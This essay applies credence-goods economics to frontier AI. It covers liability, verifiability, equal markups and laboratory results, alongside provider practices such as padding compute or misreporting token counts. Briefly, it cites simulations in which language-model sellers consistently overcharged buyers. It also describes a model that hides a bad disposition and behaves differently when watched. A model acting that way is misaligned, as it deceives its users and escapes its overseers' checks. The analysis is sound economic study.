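# Liability and Verifiability as Conditions for Honest Markets in Frontier AI

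## What a credence good is, and how AI services resemble one

A credence good is a good or service whose seller knows better than the buyer which quality the buyer needs, often even after the sale. Car repair is the usual example. The owner of a car that makes strange noises knows that something is wrong, but not whether the car needs an adjustment or a new engine. The mechanic who examines the car to find out also sells the repair. Doctors, and taxi drivers in a city the passenger does not know, have a similar advantage over their customers. So do companies that sell access to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Someone who asks a chatbot a question can rarely tell how much computation a good answer requires, how much the company used, or how carefully anyone tested the model before its release.

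Economists have identified conditions under which sellers of credence goods deal honestly with buyers who cannot judge what they need. The two that matter most here are the seller's liability for insufficient service and the buyer's ability to verify what was delivered. It is an open question whether either condition holds for frontier AI developers, the companies that train and sell the most capable general-purpose AI models.

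Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term "credence good" for a good whose quality buyers may be unable to judge even after consuming it. Economists at the time distinguished ordinary goods such as petrol, whose properties everyone knows, from search goods such as clothes, which buyers inspect before paying, and experience goods such as wine, whose quality buyers learn by consuming them. Looking back on the 1973 paper, Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, identify two sources of the problem. The customer lacks the expertise to assess the service, and one firm can do both the diagnosis and the work more cheaply than two. For example, a mechanic who has already opened a gearbox to inspect it can repair it for less than a second mechanic could. But the customer then relies on a diagnosis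 from someone who profits from the result.

Some evidence supports this worry. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. They also mention a US Department of Transportation survey that estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary.

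### The payoff table

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's simple model, each buyer has either a minor or a major problem and knows only the probability h that it is major. The seller diagnoses which it is, then provides one of two treatments. The cheap treatment costs the seller c and solves only a minor problem. The costly treatment costs C and solves either. Before subtracting the price, the buyer gains v if the problem is solved and nothing if it isn't.

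| | Buyer needs the cheap treatment | Buyer needs the costly treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer gets the cheap treatment | v | 0 |
| Buyer gets the costly treatment | v | v |

The buyer is satisfied in three of the four cases. An owner whose car runs again cannot tell whether the mechanic made the right repair or a needlessly expensive one. If the owner did not see the work, they also cannot tell which repair the mechanic made. The top right cell is the only case in which the buyer finds out, after the fact, both what the problem required and what the seller did.

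### Three kinds of cheating

Undertreatment means providing the cheap treatment when the buyer needs the costly one. The buyer loses v and the seller saves only C − c, so their combined loss is v − (C − c). This is positive because the model assumes that a working car is worth more than the costly repair. Overtreatment means providing the costly treatment when the cheap one would do, which wastes C − c. Overcharging means billing for the costly treatment after providing the cheap one. This wastes nothing by itself because it only moves money from buyer to seller, but Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that people who have paid inflated bills may put off the next repair or medical check-up.

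Each has a counterpart in AI services. Many providers charge by the token, a unit of text that may be a word or part of one, and a model can use more or fewer tokens to work towards an answer. The industry calls this extra work test-time compute. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 adjusts the depth of its reasoning by routing questions in real time. Such routing is the provider's diagnosis, and it is not dishonest. But a provider undertreats the user if it routes a hard medical question to a quick setting and returns a wrong answer that a slower setting would have avoided.

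The same paper gives a worked example of overtreatment. A provider can answer a set of questions in a low setting, with 70% accuracy at a cost of $0.25, or in a high setting, with 90% accuracy at a cost of $1. It adds a 25% margin to either cost. A user who values each percentage point of accuracy at two cents gets $1.40 of value from the low setting for about $0.31, and $1.80 from the high setting for $1.25. The user would therefore gain $1.09 after paying for the low setting, but only $0.55 after paying for the high one. The provider earns 6 cents on the low setting and 25 cents on the high one, so it chooses high, and the user stays because the only rival offers a worse deal. Unlike a new engine in a car that needed oil, the extra computation does improve the result, but it counts as overtreatment because it adds 40 cents of value for 75 cents of cost. The provider does not have to deceive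 anyone, since users in this example know the average accuracy and the price. Users who could not judge the gain in accuracy would be even easier to overtreat.

*Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) starts from that ignorance. It examines services that generate several lines of reasoning and take a majority vote among the answers. A provider can generate more lines than the question requires and claim that it needed them all to be confident, and the user typically can't check the claim. Something similar may be happening in practice. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited 15 commercial services for undisclosed lengthening of answers and flagged 7. A flagged service's responses fit the pattern, but this doesn't prove that the provider lengthened them, and the definition includes lengthening that a provider believes to be an improvement.

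A provider can overcharge without any extra computation. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* that the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. If a model produces the word "Damascus" as two tokens, the provider can report four and charge double for the same answer. Under ordinary pay-per-token pricing, the user sees only the word and the reported count, and so cannot detect or prove the misreporting.

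Real cases can combine the categories. A provider that bills for a large model while running a smaller, cheaper one overcharges on every question. It also undertreats on questions that only the large model could have answered. But overtreatment and overcharging tend to exclude each other. A mechanic whose customer cannot see the work has no reason to install an unnecessary engine, because he can charge for one without installing it. Overtreatment becomes attractive once the customer can check what the mechanic did.

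### Two meanings of the term

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes two ways economists use the term "credence good". In the first, the buyer does not know what he needs but experiences the result, as with car repair. In the second, the buyer knows exactly what he wants but never observes whether he got it. Examples include electricity generated with low emissions and tuna caught by methods that spare dolphins, which tastes the same as other tuna. In their 2006 model, Dulleck and Kerschbamer proved that liability or verifiability can keep sellers of the first kind of good honest. The 2011 experiment also concerns that kind.

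A wrong answer from a chatbot can fit the repair pattern. A user whose program still fails after the chatbot's help is like the owner whose car will not start. But the payoff table assumes that the buyer notices failure, which is often doubtful with AI. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, lists errors that users may miss, such as fluent answers with fabricated citations, programs that fail only in rare cases, and wrong legal or medical advice that persuades a layman. Users discover some of these errors later, perhaps after acting on them, and never discover others. The preprint credits the underlying idea to a 2022 experimental study by Biermann and colleagues, which found that people can perceive algorithmic advice as a credence good even after using it repeatedly.

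A model's hidden dispositions are closer to the tuna. Suppose a hospital wants a model that will not mislead its staff and will behave the same whether or not anyone is watching. The hospital knows what it wants but has no way to see whether it got it, since a model with a bad disposition and a model without one may give the same answers through months of ordinary use. The comparison is imperfect because a shopper who buys the wrong tuna never suffers for it, whereas a bad disposition may eventually do serious damage that the hospital will notice.

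The difference affects which remedies can work. Liability depends on somebody noticing a failure, so it offers little protection while the defect stays invisible. Proof of what the seller delivered would fully solve the problem for tuna, because the buyer already knows what he wants, but a car owner would still not know whether the engine needed replacing.

### The model applied to AI developers

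In the simplest arrangement, the developer is the seller, and the buyer is a person with a subscription or a business that builds the model into its own products. Cloud platforms and other intermediaries also resell access, so the company that delivers the computation may not be the one that trained the model. Two services can correspond to the treatment. One is the computation spent on a particular question. The other is the safety work behind the model, which means testing it for dangerous abilities, training it away from harmful behaviour, and building safeguards around it.

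| | Car repair | Computation for a question | Safety work behind a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the buyer does not know | Whether the car needs an adjustment or a new engine | How much computation the question requires | How much testing and protection the intended use requires |
| Cheap treatment | Adjustment | Less computation | Superficial safety work |
| Costly treatment | New engine | More computation | Thorough safety work |
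| Sign of undertreatment | The car does not run | A wrong answer, if the user notices | Often none until something goes wrong |
| Who else can be hurt | Other road users | People affected by decisions based on the answer | Anyone within reach of the system's failures or misuse |

The computation column follows the original closely. The provider judges each question, chooses how much work to do, and charges according to that amount. Safety work fits less well, because a developer does most of it once for a whole model and sells the same model to a novelist and to a bank. Zhang and colleagues make a similar reservation about AI in general, noting that a platform may not tailor its treatment to the individual user as a doctor does. Even so, a lightly tested model may serve the novelist well but not the bank, and neither buyer is well placed to judge how much testing its use requires.

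A more serious difficulty is that an AI developer may know less than the seller in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model. In that model, diagnosis always reveals the buyer's problem, and the right treatment always solves it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer deliberately exclude sellers who differ in their ability to diagnose and sellers whose diagnostic effort nobody can observe. A developer knows how many tests it ran and how much it spent on them, but it may not know whether its AI model has a dangerous disposition that the tests missed. It therefore has a solid information advantage over the buyer about the work it did, but a much weaker one about what that work achieved.

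The payoff table also omits third parties, people harmed by an AI system who are neither its buyer nor its developer. Other credence goods can harm third parties too, as when a botched brake repair kills a pedestrian. The omission matters more for AI because one model serves a very large number of buyers at once, and because some buyers may want to use it against other people. Those buyers may be satisfied with superficial safety work.

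### Liability, verifiability and verifiable outcomes

The liability condition holds when the law or a contract makes it impossible or unprofitable for a seller to provide the cheap treatment to a buyer who needs the expensive one. The verifiability condition holds when the buyer can observe and prove which treatment the seller delivered, though not whether it was the one the buyer needed. In the standard model, either condition is enough for honest service, given some assumptions about the market.

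Verifiability in this sense concerns the treatment, and it differs from a verifiable outcome, which is a success or failure that someone can prove to a court or other third party. Dulleck and Kerschbamer open with the advice to have the mechanic put the replaced part in the trunk of the car. The old part is evidence of the treatment, but it doesn't show the outcome, which is whether the car now runs. A taxi ride provides both kinds of evidence, since the meter registers time and distance, and arrival at the right address shows that the ride succeeded. An AI service can easily provide one kind without the other. A trustworthy record of which model ran and how many tokens it produced would prove the treatment, but not that the answer was right. When a program written by AI passes its tests, that is evidence of the outcome, but it doesn't show what computation produced the program. Similarly,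 proof that a developer tested a model thoroughly is not proof that the model is safe.

To hold a seller liable for a bad outcome, the buyer must be able to prove that outcome to a court. A patient knows whether the pain has gone but can hardly prove it to a judge, and a dishonest patient could claim that it persists. Even a proven failure may be weak evidence about the seller's conduct, since the right treatment for many illnesses works only some of the time. AI services have the same problem. In the worked example above, the low setting gives a wrong answer 30% of the time and the high setting 10%. A wrong answer is therefore grounds for suspecting that the provider used the low setting, but a provider that did everything it should have done would still be wrong on one question in ten.

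## Why liability or verifiability is enough in the standard model

Under Proposition 1 of Dulleck and Kerschbamer's 2006 paper, a market for a credence good will be honest if homogeneity and commitment hold, along with either liability or verifiability. Every buyer then gets the treatment he needs, and no money is wasted. Homogeneity means that buyers all have the same chance h of a major problem and gain the same value v from a solution. Commitment means that each buyer accepts treatment from the seller who diagnosed him.

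It is surprising that either condition is enough, because neither prevents every kind of cheating. A liable seller can't undertreat but could still overtreat or overcharge. Verifiability rules out overcharging, but the seller could still provide the wrong treatment. The proof shows that in both cases the seller earns the most by posting prices that remove her remaining reason to cheat.

This result depends on the order of events. The seller posts a price for each of two treatments before any buyer visits her. The buyer sees both prices and decides whether to visit. If he does, she diagnoses the problem, provides a treatment and charges one of the posted prices. He can't judge her diagnosis, but he can work out in advance which treatment would earn her more.

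This example uses the numbers from the 2011 experiment by Dulleck and colleagues. A solved problem is worth 10 to the buyer, who is equally likely to need the cheap treatment, which costs the seller 2, or the expensive one, which costs 6. If the buyer doesn't visit the seller, each receives an outside option of 1.6. Diagnosis is free and prices must be whole numbers. Honest treatment costs the seller 4 on average, so an honest visit creates an average gain of 6 for them to divide.

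### Verifiability and equal markups

Under verifiability, the seller has to charge for the treatment she provided. Suppose she posts prices of 6 for the cheap treatment and 9 for the costly one. She earns 4 on the first and 3 on the second, so she will provide the cheap one whatever the diagnosis. The buyer expects to pay 6 for an even chance of gaining 10, so he does not buy. If she posts 5 and 10 instead, she earns 3 and 4 and will always provide the costly treatment. The buyer would pay 10 for something worth 10, so again he does not buy.

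At the equal-markup prices of 6 and 10, the seller earns 4 on either treatment, so she gains nothing from a false diagnosis. The buyer's problem is certain to be solved, and he pays 8 on average, which leaves him with 2, more than he would get from his outside option. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2009), in *Verifiability in Markets for Credence Goods*, calculate the most that a buyer would accept under each type of price list.

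| Type of price list | What the seller provides | Highest price buyers accept | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same profit on both treatments | Whatever the buyer needs | 10 for the costly treatment, with 6 for the cheap one | 4 |
| More profit on the costly treatment | Always the costly treatment | 8 for the costly treatment | 2 |
| More profit on the cheap treatment | Always the cheap treatment | 3 for the cheap treatment | 1 |

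A single seller therefore posts 6 and 10. If fractions were allowed she would post 6.4 and 10.4 and leave the buyer exactly 1.6.

Lemma 1 of the 2006 paper generalizes the argument. Always providing the costly treatment wastes C − c on every buyer with a minor problem, an average of (1 − h)(C − c), or 2 in the example. Always providing the cheap treatment leaves major problems unsolved and loses h(v − (C − c)) on average, or 3 in the example. Buyers foresee either loss and will pay that much less, so the seller is honest because dishonesty would reduce her profit from 4 to 2 or 1.

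Competition changes who gains but not how buyers are treated. With two or more sellers, price-cutting drives the markup on both treatments to zero, and buyers keep the whole gain. In the experiment, a seller who attracts no buyers still receives 1.6, so theory predicts slightly higher prices, usually 3 and 7.

To meet the equal-markup rule, a provider has to add the same number of cents, not the same percentage, to the cost of each setting. Verifiability alone would not make the provider in the earlier example from *Test-Time Compute Games* honest, because its 25% margin earns it more on the high setting.

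Dulleck and Kerschbamer see signs of equal markups among insurance brokers and travel agents, and in garages that set standard times for each job and charge a uniform hourly rate. But they admit that "something is missing" from such models. Suppose a car needs either a new fuse or a new engine. With equal markups, the garage would earn as much profit on the fuse as on the engine, which would outrage most customers. They suspect that this is why people still fear being sold an unnecessary engine, even when they can see the work and refuse to pay for a car that doesn't run.

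The fear is less justified when the garage is busy. If every hour is already booked, the mechanic can only spend an hour on an unnecessary engine by turning away another paying customer, so equal profit per hour is enough to keep him honest. The authors half-seriously advise choosing an expert with a long queue. Per-token pricing with a fixed margin per token should work the same way. A provider whose chips are fully occupied gains nothing by padding one user's answer, because it could have sold those tokens to someone else. If chips are idle, however, each extra token adds to its profit.

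### Liability and the flat price

Now suppose the seller must solve the buyer's problem, but he can't see which treatment she provides. Liability prevents her from doing too little, and she won't provide the costly treatment when the cheap one would do, since that would raise her costs without changing the bill. She therefore provides the cheapest sufficient treatment, which is also the efficient one.

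The seller is still tempted to bill every buyer for the costly treatment. Buyers expect this and ignore the lower price on the list, so she in effect charges one flat price whatever she posts (Lemma 2). In the example, a buyer will pay 8, which leaves him 2, but not 9, which would leave him only 1. The seller charges 8 and spends 4 on average, so she earns 4. Her earnings and the buyer's average gain are the same as under verifiability.

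Under verifiability, a buyer with a minor problem pays 6 and a buyer with a major one pays 10. Under liability, both pay 8, so the flat price also insures buyers against the higher price of a major problem. When sellers compete, the flat price falls to the average cost of honest treatment, c + h(C − c), which is 4 here, though in the experiment the sellers' outside option keeps the predicted price at about 5.

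A liable seller who posts prices of 5 and 8 and always bills 8 overcharges half her customers, but they expected to pay 8 and lose nothing by it. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) found this pattern in a simulated market where large language models played both buyers and sellers. Under liability, the sellers consistently overcharged, except those the researchers had given a dislike of unequal payoffs, and all the buyers still chose to trade. However, prices stayed close to 8, the price a single seller would charge. Several sellers were competing, so the theoretical prediction was 5.

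Dulleck and Kerschbamer give the American health maintenance organisation as a real example of flat pricing. It charges each member a fixed amount and provides whatever care that member needs. A monthly chatbot subscription has the same form, but a flat price only keeps the seller honest if she is liable. A seller who charges 8 for either treatment earns 6 on the cheap one and 2 on the costly one. Without liability, she would undertreat everyone who needed the costly treatment, and a subscription gives an AI provider the same reason to save on computation.

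The flat price also requires the seller to commit to providing the treatment at the price she posted, a condition that *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) lists alongside the buyer's commitment. At a competitive flat price of 4, she loses 2 on every major problem, so she would like to turn those buyers away after diagnosing them. If she may do so, the competitive flat price rises to 6, the cost of treating a major problem. Usage limits on an AI subscription may work similarly, since they let the provider avoid its most expensive work.

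### Both conditions together

With both conditions in force, the seller can only be tempted to overtreat. By Lemma 3, the costly treatment must then earn her no more than the cheap one. In the example, a single seller can post prices of 6 and 10, 7 and 9, or 8 and 8. Under each pair, a buyer pays 8 on average and the seller earns 4. Under verifiability alone, prices of 7 and 9 would lead her to undertreat, and buyers would stay away. Buyers can accept the same prices when liability also holds, because it prevents undertreatment. This rule is less strict than requiring equal margins, because a buyer who doesn't know the seller's precise margins only has to be confident that the costly treatment doesn't have the larger one.

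A taxi ride comes close to meeting both conditions. The fixed starting fee makes short rides relatively more profitable, in line with Lemma 3. But on a quiet night the driver's time is worth almost nothing, and a detour still adds to the fare. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer cite a field experiment in which about 45% of drivers took at least a short detour and 11% overcharged, for example by inventing surcharges or manipulating the meter. A taxi meter is therefore only partial protection, and a token count reported by the provider itself is weaker still.

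### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that diagnosis is perfect and effortless, as in the previous section, and later work often keeps this assumption. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), for instance, simulates markets of AI agents in which each seller gets a free diagnosis that is always right.

The standard model also assumes that buyers know the seller's costs, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer call "obviously a very strong assumption". Without that knowledge, a buyer can't tell whether markups are equal. *Why Don’t People Trust Experts?* drops the assumption and finds mistreatment in a wide range of markets. But this is mainly a problem for verifiability. Under liability, a buyer can compare the flat price with what a solution is worth to him without knowing the seller's costs.

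The proof's assumptions about the seller's character are similarly asymmetric. Under verifiability, a seller with equal markups earns the same whether or not she is honest, and the model assumes that she then chooses honesty and that everyone knows it. A slight feeling of guilt would justify this assumption. Without it, other outcomes are possible, including one in which buyers believe that sellers with equal markups will mistreat them. The model needs no such assumption for a liable seller with a flat price, because the cheapest sufficient treatment is strictly more profitable for her than any other she is allowed to provide. Honesty under verifiability is therefore more fragile, even in theory. The argument for it can fail if a seller dislikes her customers, miscalculates by one unit or faces buyers who misjudge her costs.

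Because the model leaves out third parties, an outcome that Proposition 1 calls efficient may still harm them.

The standard model also has only two problems and two treatments. Dulleck and Kerschbamer say that many of their results survive when there are more. But Liu and Ma (2022), in *Equilibrium Information in Credence Goods*, study a model in which the buyer's loss can take any value within a range. The expert privately observes the loss and offers to repair it at a price. In every equilibrium, some losses worth repairing go unrepaired.

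Economists have mostly studied markets where one of the two conditions already holds. Dulleck and Kerschbamer noticed that every earlier paper had assumed either liability or verifiability, often without saying so, and *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets* (2023) sorts later papers into the same two groups. Proposition 1 explains why the choice of assumption mattered so much to these papers' results, but not how a market comes to satisfy either condition. In the worked example, a single seller and her buyers don't trade if neither condition holds.

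### When buyers differ

Dulleck and Kerschbamer concede that the homogeneity assumption is never strictly true. Dropping it does no harm if sellers compete on price, but it can if one seller has market power.

A small variation on the example shows how. Suppose that treatments are verifiable and there is a single seller, who can post only one price list. Half the buyers have a one in four chance of a major problem, and the other half have a three in four chance. With prices of 5 and 9, she attracts everyone and earns 3 per buyer. With prices of 7 and 11, she attracts only the low-risk buyers. She earns 5 from each of them and receives her outside option of 1.6 for each of the others, an average of 3.3. She therefore prefers the second list, and the high-risk buyers go untreated even though treating them would be worthwhile. Lemma 4 describes this outcome. It is the ordinary harm of monopoly,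 and the buyers who are treated are treated honestly.

In Lemma 5, the seller can post more than one price list. She keeps the prices of 7 and 11 for low-risk buyers and adds a second offer of the costly treatment for 8, with no serious diagnosis. High-risk buyers accept it. Low-risk buyers have no reason to switch, since they already pay 8 on average under the first list. The seller now earns 5 from each low-risk buyer and 2 from each high-risk buyer, an average of 3.5 because each group is half the market. But one in four high-risk buyers gets the costly treatment when the cheap one would have been enough. The seller can't offer high-risk buyers an honest diagnosis at a price they would accept, because low-risk buyers would then choose that offer too.

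If buyers differ in how much they value a solution, rather than in their risk, some suffer undertreatment instead. In both versions the seller uses poor advice to sort her customers. The paper treats the computer trade as a mild example, where warehouses sell a limited range cheaply without advice and specialist dealers help customers choose.

Buyers of frontier AI differ at least as much as buyers of computers. A provider with market power might sell two plans, one that routes each question to a suitable model and one that runs the largest model on everything. The second plan would suit customers whose questions are usually hard, though it would waste computation on their easy ones. A provider can have market power because it has few rivals, but Dulleck and Kerschbamer also mention customer loyalty, search costs and tight capacity as sources.

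### Second opinions

The commitment assumption is reasonable when the mechanic has already opened the gearbox, but much less so when a second diagnosis is cheap. The assumption matters under liability because the price is flat.

Suppose competing sellers all charge a flat 4, and each diagnosis costs the buyer 1 in time and fees. Buyers with minor problems pay 4 for work that costs the seller 2, so they subsidise buyers with major problems, whose work costs 6. A new seller can offer the cheap treatment at 2.50 and price the costly one too high for anyone to accept. A buyer who tries her first expects to spend 4.75 in total, including a second diagnosis if he needs one, against 5 if he goes straight to a flat-price seller. She therefore attracts everyone, treats the minor problems and leaves the major ones to her rivals, who lose 2 on each.

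This makes the flat price unsustainable. In Lemma 7, the market ends with two kinds of seller, one providing the cheap treatment at 2 and the other the costly treatment at 6. Buyers visit a cheap seller first. She tells them the truth because liability forbids her to sell the cheap treatment to someone who needs the costly one. The half who need the costly treatment then go to a seller who provides it. Everyone still gets the right treatment, but buyers now spend 5.50 on average because half of them pay for two diagnoses. This can happen whenever a diagnosis costs the buyer less than (C − c)(1 − h), which is 2 in the example. A possible real case is small backyard garages that do minor repairs alongside certified dealers who do everything.

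Rigid prices lead to a worse result (Lemma 6). Suppose that a diagnosis costs the buyer 0.4 and that prices are fixed at 3.6 and 6. Liable sellers then tell half of the buyers with minor problems that they need the costly treatment. A buyer who hears this has a one in six chance of saving 2.4 by going elsewhere, which is worth 0.4, exactly the cost of another diagnosis. He therefore sometimes accepts and sometimes leaves. A seller earns 1.6 for certain by telling the truth and 4 with a probability of 40% by lying, which also averages 1.6. Cheating persists at a steady rate, and some buyers pay for two diagnoses. If sellers can change their prices, a specialist in the cheap treatment undercuts them and this pattern disappears.

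Verifiability prevents all of this because each price can follow the cost of its own treatment. A newcomer then has no subsidy to exploit, and buyers have no reason to seek a second opinion. Lemma 8 shows that equal-markup prices remain the only outcome even if buyers can leave after the diagnosis.

The commitment assumption fails for a short question to a chatbot, because a user can put the same question to a rival company's model within seconds. Users who try a small, cheap model first and move to a larger one when dissatisfied behave like the buyers in Lemma 7. But the cheap seller in Lemma 7 is liable, so she admits when she can't help. A small model whose provider isn't liable may well give a wrong answer instead, and the user may never try the larger model.

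A rival model's answer also differs from a second mechanic's diagnosis. It shows whether the two models agree, which is some evidence about the outcome, though both may make the same mistake. It doesn't show how much computation the question needed, how much the first provider used, or how well the first model was tested for safety. Long tasks are more like the gearbox example, because a model that has spent hours reading a company's software has done much of the work of changing it, and a rival would have to start again.

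Kim (2025), in *Trust, but Verify*, studies a related case in which a buyer uses a cheap AI tool to check a human expert. The expert is the only seller and is liable for solving the problem, but the buyer can't see which treatment he receives. After hearing the expert's recommendation, the buyer decides how much to spend on checking it. He gains from the market when checking has an intermediate cost, but not when it is free or impossibly expensive. With a moderate cost of checking, he can credibly refuse to check or buy at a high price, so the expert has to cut the price of the costly treatment to make checking worthwhile, and the buyer keeps the difference. When checking is free, the buyer loses this bargaining power and the expert takes the whole gain.

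In Kim's model the expert must also cheat some of the time, since nobody would pay to check an expert who was always honest. This result differs from Proposition 1 because the two models make different assumptions about value. Kim assumes that the costly treatment costs more than a solution is worth to the average buyer, so a buyer won't pay for it without some evidence that he needs it. In the worked example a solution is always worth 10 and never costs more than 6, and there is a flat price at which every buyer will accept treatment without checking.

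### Doubts about imposing liability

Liability requires less of buyers than verifiability does, but a court or a contract has to enforce it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer doubt that such enforcement is practical in two of their main examples.

A bad repair may take a while to fail, so the mechanic's liability would have to last long enough to cover it. Over that time, the car may also break down for reasons that have nothing to do with him. If he had to pay for any breakdown, the owner would also have less reason to look after the car. Similarly, a program written by AI may run for months before it fails, and by then the customer may have altered it.

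Medicine is harder still because, besides the chance failures and dishonest patients mentioned in the previous section, some illnesses have no sufficient treatment, and a doctor could claim success when she knows the treatment failed. The authors think the Hippocratic Oath, or a doctor's own conscience, may be a reasonable substitute for legal liability when the seller is an individual physician, but they don't think it works for profit-seeking institutions.

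Dulleck and Kerschbamer use health maintenance organisations as their example. Patients complained that these organisations provided cheap care when they needed expensive care, as the model predicts when a seller charges a flat price without being liable. The organisations had also sought, and sometimes received, relief from liability through government intervention. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention a more innocent explanation, which they admit may be naive: an organisation that provides cheap care only when it is sufficient will still provide it more often than doctors paid by insurers do, and patients may mistake this for neglect. The complaints alone don't show which explanation is right, because a patient who receives cheap care doesn't know whether he needed more.

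## What laboratory markets show about the two conditions

An experimenter who runs a laboratory market knows what every buyer needed and what every seller provided, whereas a patient who received cheap care can only suspect undertreatment. Dulleck and colleagues used this advantage in a 2011 experiment that tested liability and verifiability separately and together. Liability worked nearly as well as the theory predicts. Verifiability did not help buyers who faced a single seller and helped only partly when sellers competed.

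### The 2011 experiment

The 936 participants were undergraduates who played for money, earning 14 euros on average in a session of about an hour and a half. The costs and values were those of the worked example in the previous section. Each group had four sellers and four buyers, who kept their roles for 16 rounds. In every round the sellers posted two prices and the buyers decided whether to trade. A buyer then learned only what he had earned, which let him work out the price he had paid and whether his problem was solved.

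The researchers switched four features on or off, which made 16 versions of the market, and each student played in only one version. Two of the features were liability and verifiability, and the software blocked any choice that either one ruled out. The third, competition, let each buyer choose among all four sellers; otherwise the software paired him with one at random. The fourth, reputation, let a buyer recognise a seller he had met before, though he never saw how she had treated other buyers.

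These are the results without competition or reputation:

| | Buyers who traded | Efficiency | Major problems undertreated | Buyer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither condition | 45% | 18% | 53% | 1.00 |
| Verifiability only | 50% | 16% | 60% | 1.06 |
| Liability only | 82% | 84% | Impossible | 2.12 |
| Both conditions | 82% | 81% | Impossible | 2.37 |

Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that buyers and sellers achieved. A buyer and seller who don't trade receive 3.2 between them, and an honest trade yields 6 on average. With neither liability nor verifiability, the average pair received 3.69, an efficiency of 18%.

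Theory predicted no trade in the first row, where neither condition was in force, and full efficiency in the other three. That market did better than predicted because some sellers were honest without being compelled. In it, 27% of sellers gave every buyer the right treatment in all 16 rounds, while a similar share always provided the cheap treatment and charged for the costly one. Even so, buyers in both markets without liability earned less than the 1.6 they would have got by staying out.

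Buyers were slow to learn this. They returned to the market 57% of the time after a successful treatment and 32% of the time after undertreatment, so a bad experience did deter them. But a buyer with a minor problem is satisfied with the cheap treatment and does not learn how the same seller would have treated a major one.

Liability made buyers better off, even though they paid more. The average price was 7.77 with liability alone, compared with 7.08 with neither condition, and sellers also earned more. Liable sellers overcharged in 75% of the cases where they could, less than the 100% that theory predicts. Overtreatment was rare in all four markets, at 6% or less.

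### Why verifiability failed

Under verifiability, sellers posted the equal-markup prices that theory predicts in only about 4% of cases. About 95% of their price lists gave them a higher markup on the cheap treatment. The most common list, at 38% of the total, charged 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the costly one.

Those prices look odd in theory, but their appeal is that an honest seller and her buyer always share the gains equally. Each gains 4 when the problem is minor and 2 when it is major. But a seller who gives the cheap treatment to a buyer with a major problem earns 4 instead of 2, and the buyer loses 6. Buyers could not tell whether a seller who posted 6 and 8 was being fair or intended to cheat.

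Equal markups might not have helped much even if sellers had posted them more often. The few times sellers posted them, they overtreated 40% of the buyers with minor problems. The usual equal-markup prices were 4 and 8, which earn the seller 2 on either treatment. At these prices, a buyer with a minor problem gains 6 if treated honestly, three times what the seller earns. If she sells him the costly treatment instead, he gains only 2 and she still earns 2. A seller who resents earning less than her customer therefore has a reason to overtreat him.

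In *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods*, Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck (2017) developed this into a general explanation. They ran new experiments in which sellers could not set prices, and inferred from each seller's choice of treatments how she weighed the buyer's earnings against her own. According to the working-paper version, fewer than a quarter of the participants behaved as the standard model assumes. Some sellers will give up a little money to raise the two sides' combined earnings. Others dislike inequality, so they help a buyer who is worse off than they are and may harm one who is better off. A few want to earn more than the buyer.

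This mixture of motives affects each type of market differently. With neither condition, the standard model predicts the worst outcome, so generous sellers can only improve on it. With verifiability and equal markups, it predicts perfect honesty, so resentful sellers can only make things worse, and harming a buyer costs them nothing. Kerschbamer and colleagues conclude that this is why markets without verifiability did better than predicted and markets with it did worse. Liability works with both kinds of seller. A liable seller can still overtreat, but if she was going to charge the higher price anyway, overtreating raises her own costs without hurting the buyer, so neither generosity nor spite gives her a reason to do it.

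The 2011 paper adds two compatible explanations from the buyer's side. Undertreatment leaves a buyer with a loss, whereas overcharging usually only reduces his gain. He also notices undertreatment but not overcharging. If people avoid markets where they might lose money or discover they were cheated, they will especially avoid markets without liability.

Dulleck and colleagues therefore withdrew the advice two of them had given in a 2006 paper, to have the mechanic put the replaced part in the trunk of the car. They call verifiability "practically of no help", although their results from competitive markets suggest that this is too harsh.

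### Competition and reputation

In each cell below, the first figure is the share of buyers who traded and the second is efficiency.

| | Competition | Reputation | Competition and reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither condition | 73%, 13% | 63%, 27% | 85%, 14% |
| Verifiability only | 88%, 34% | 60%, 30% | 93%, 46% |
| Liability only | 99%, 92% | 76%, 72% | 98%, 96% |
| Both conditions | 98%, 88% | 76%, 71% | 99%, 93% |

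Competition cut prices by about two units, and many more buyers traded as a result. But without liability or verifiability, sellers undertreated 73% of major problems. Efficiency stayed as low as before because a seller who gives everyone the cheap treatment creates an average of 3 units per visit, slightly less than the 3.2 that she and the buyer could have had without trading.

When sellers were liable, competition moved most of the gains to buyers, whose average earnings rose from 2.12 to 4.56. Sellers earned 1.23 each, less than they would have earned by not selling at all.

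Without liability or verifiability, reputation did little. It raised trade from 45% to 63% and reduced overcharging from 88% to 62%, but sellers still undertreated more than half of the major problems. Buyers trusted the sellers they recognised too much and earned only 0.75 on average. The paper contrasts this with earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, in which reputation had a much larger effect. Every buyer in those experiments needed the costly treatment and so always detected cheating. A seller of credence goods can cheat and keep a good reputation because many of her customers would have been satisfied either way.

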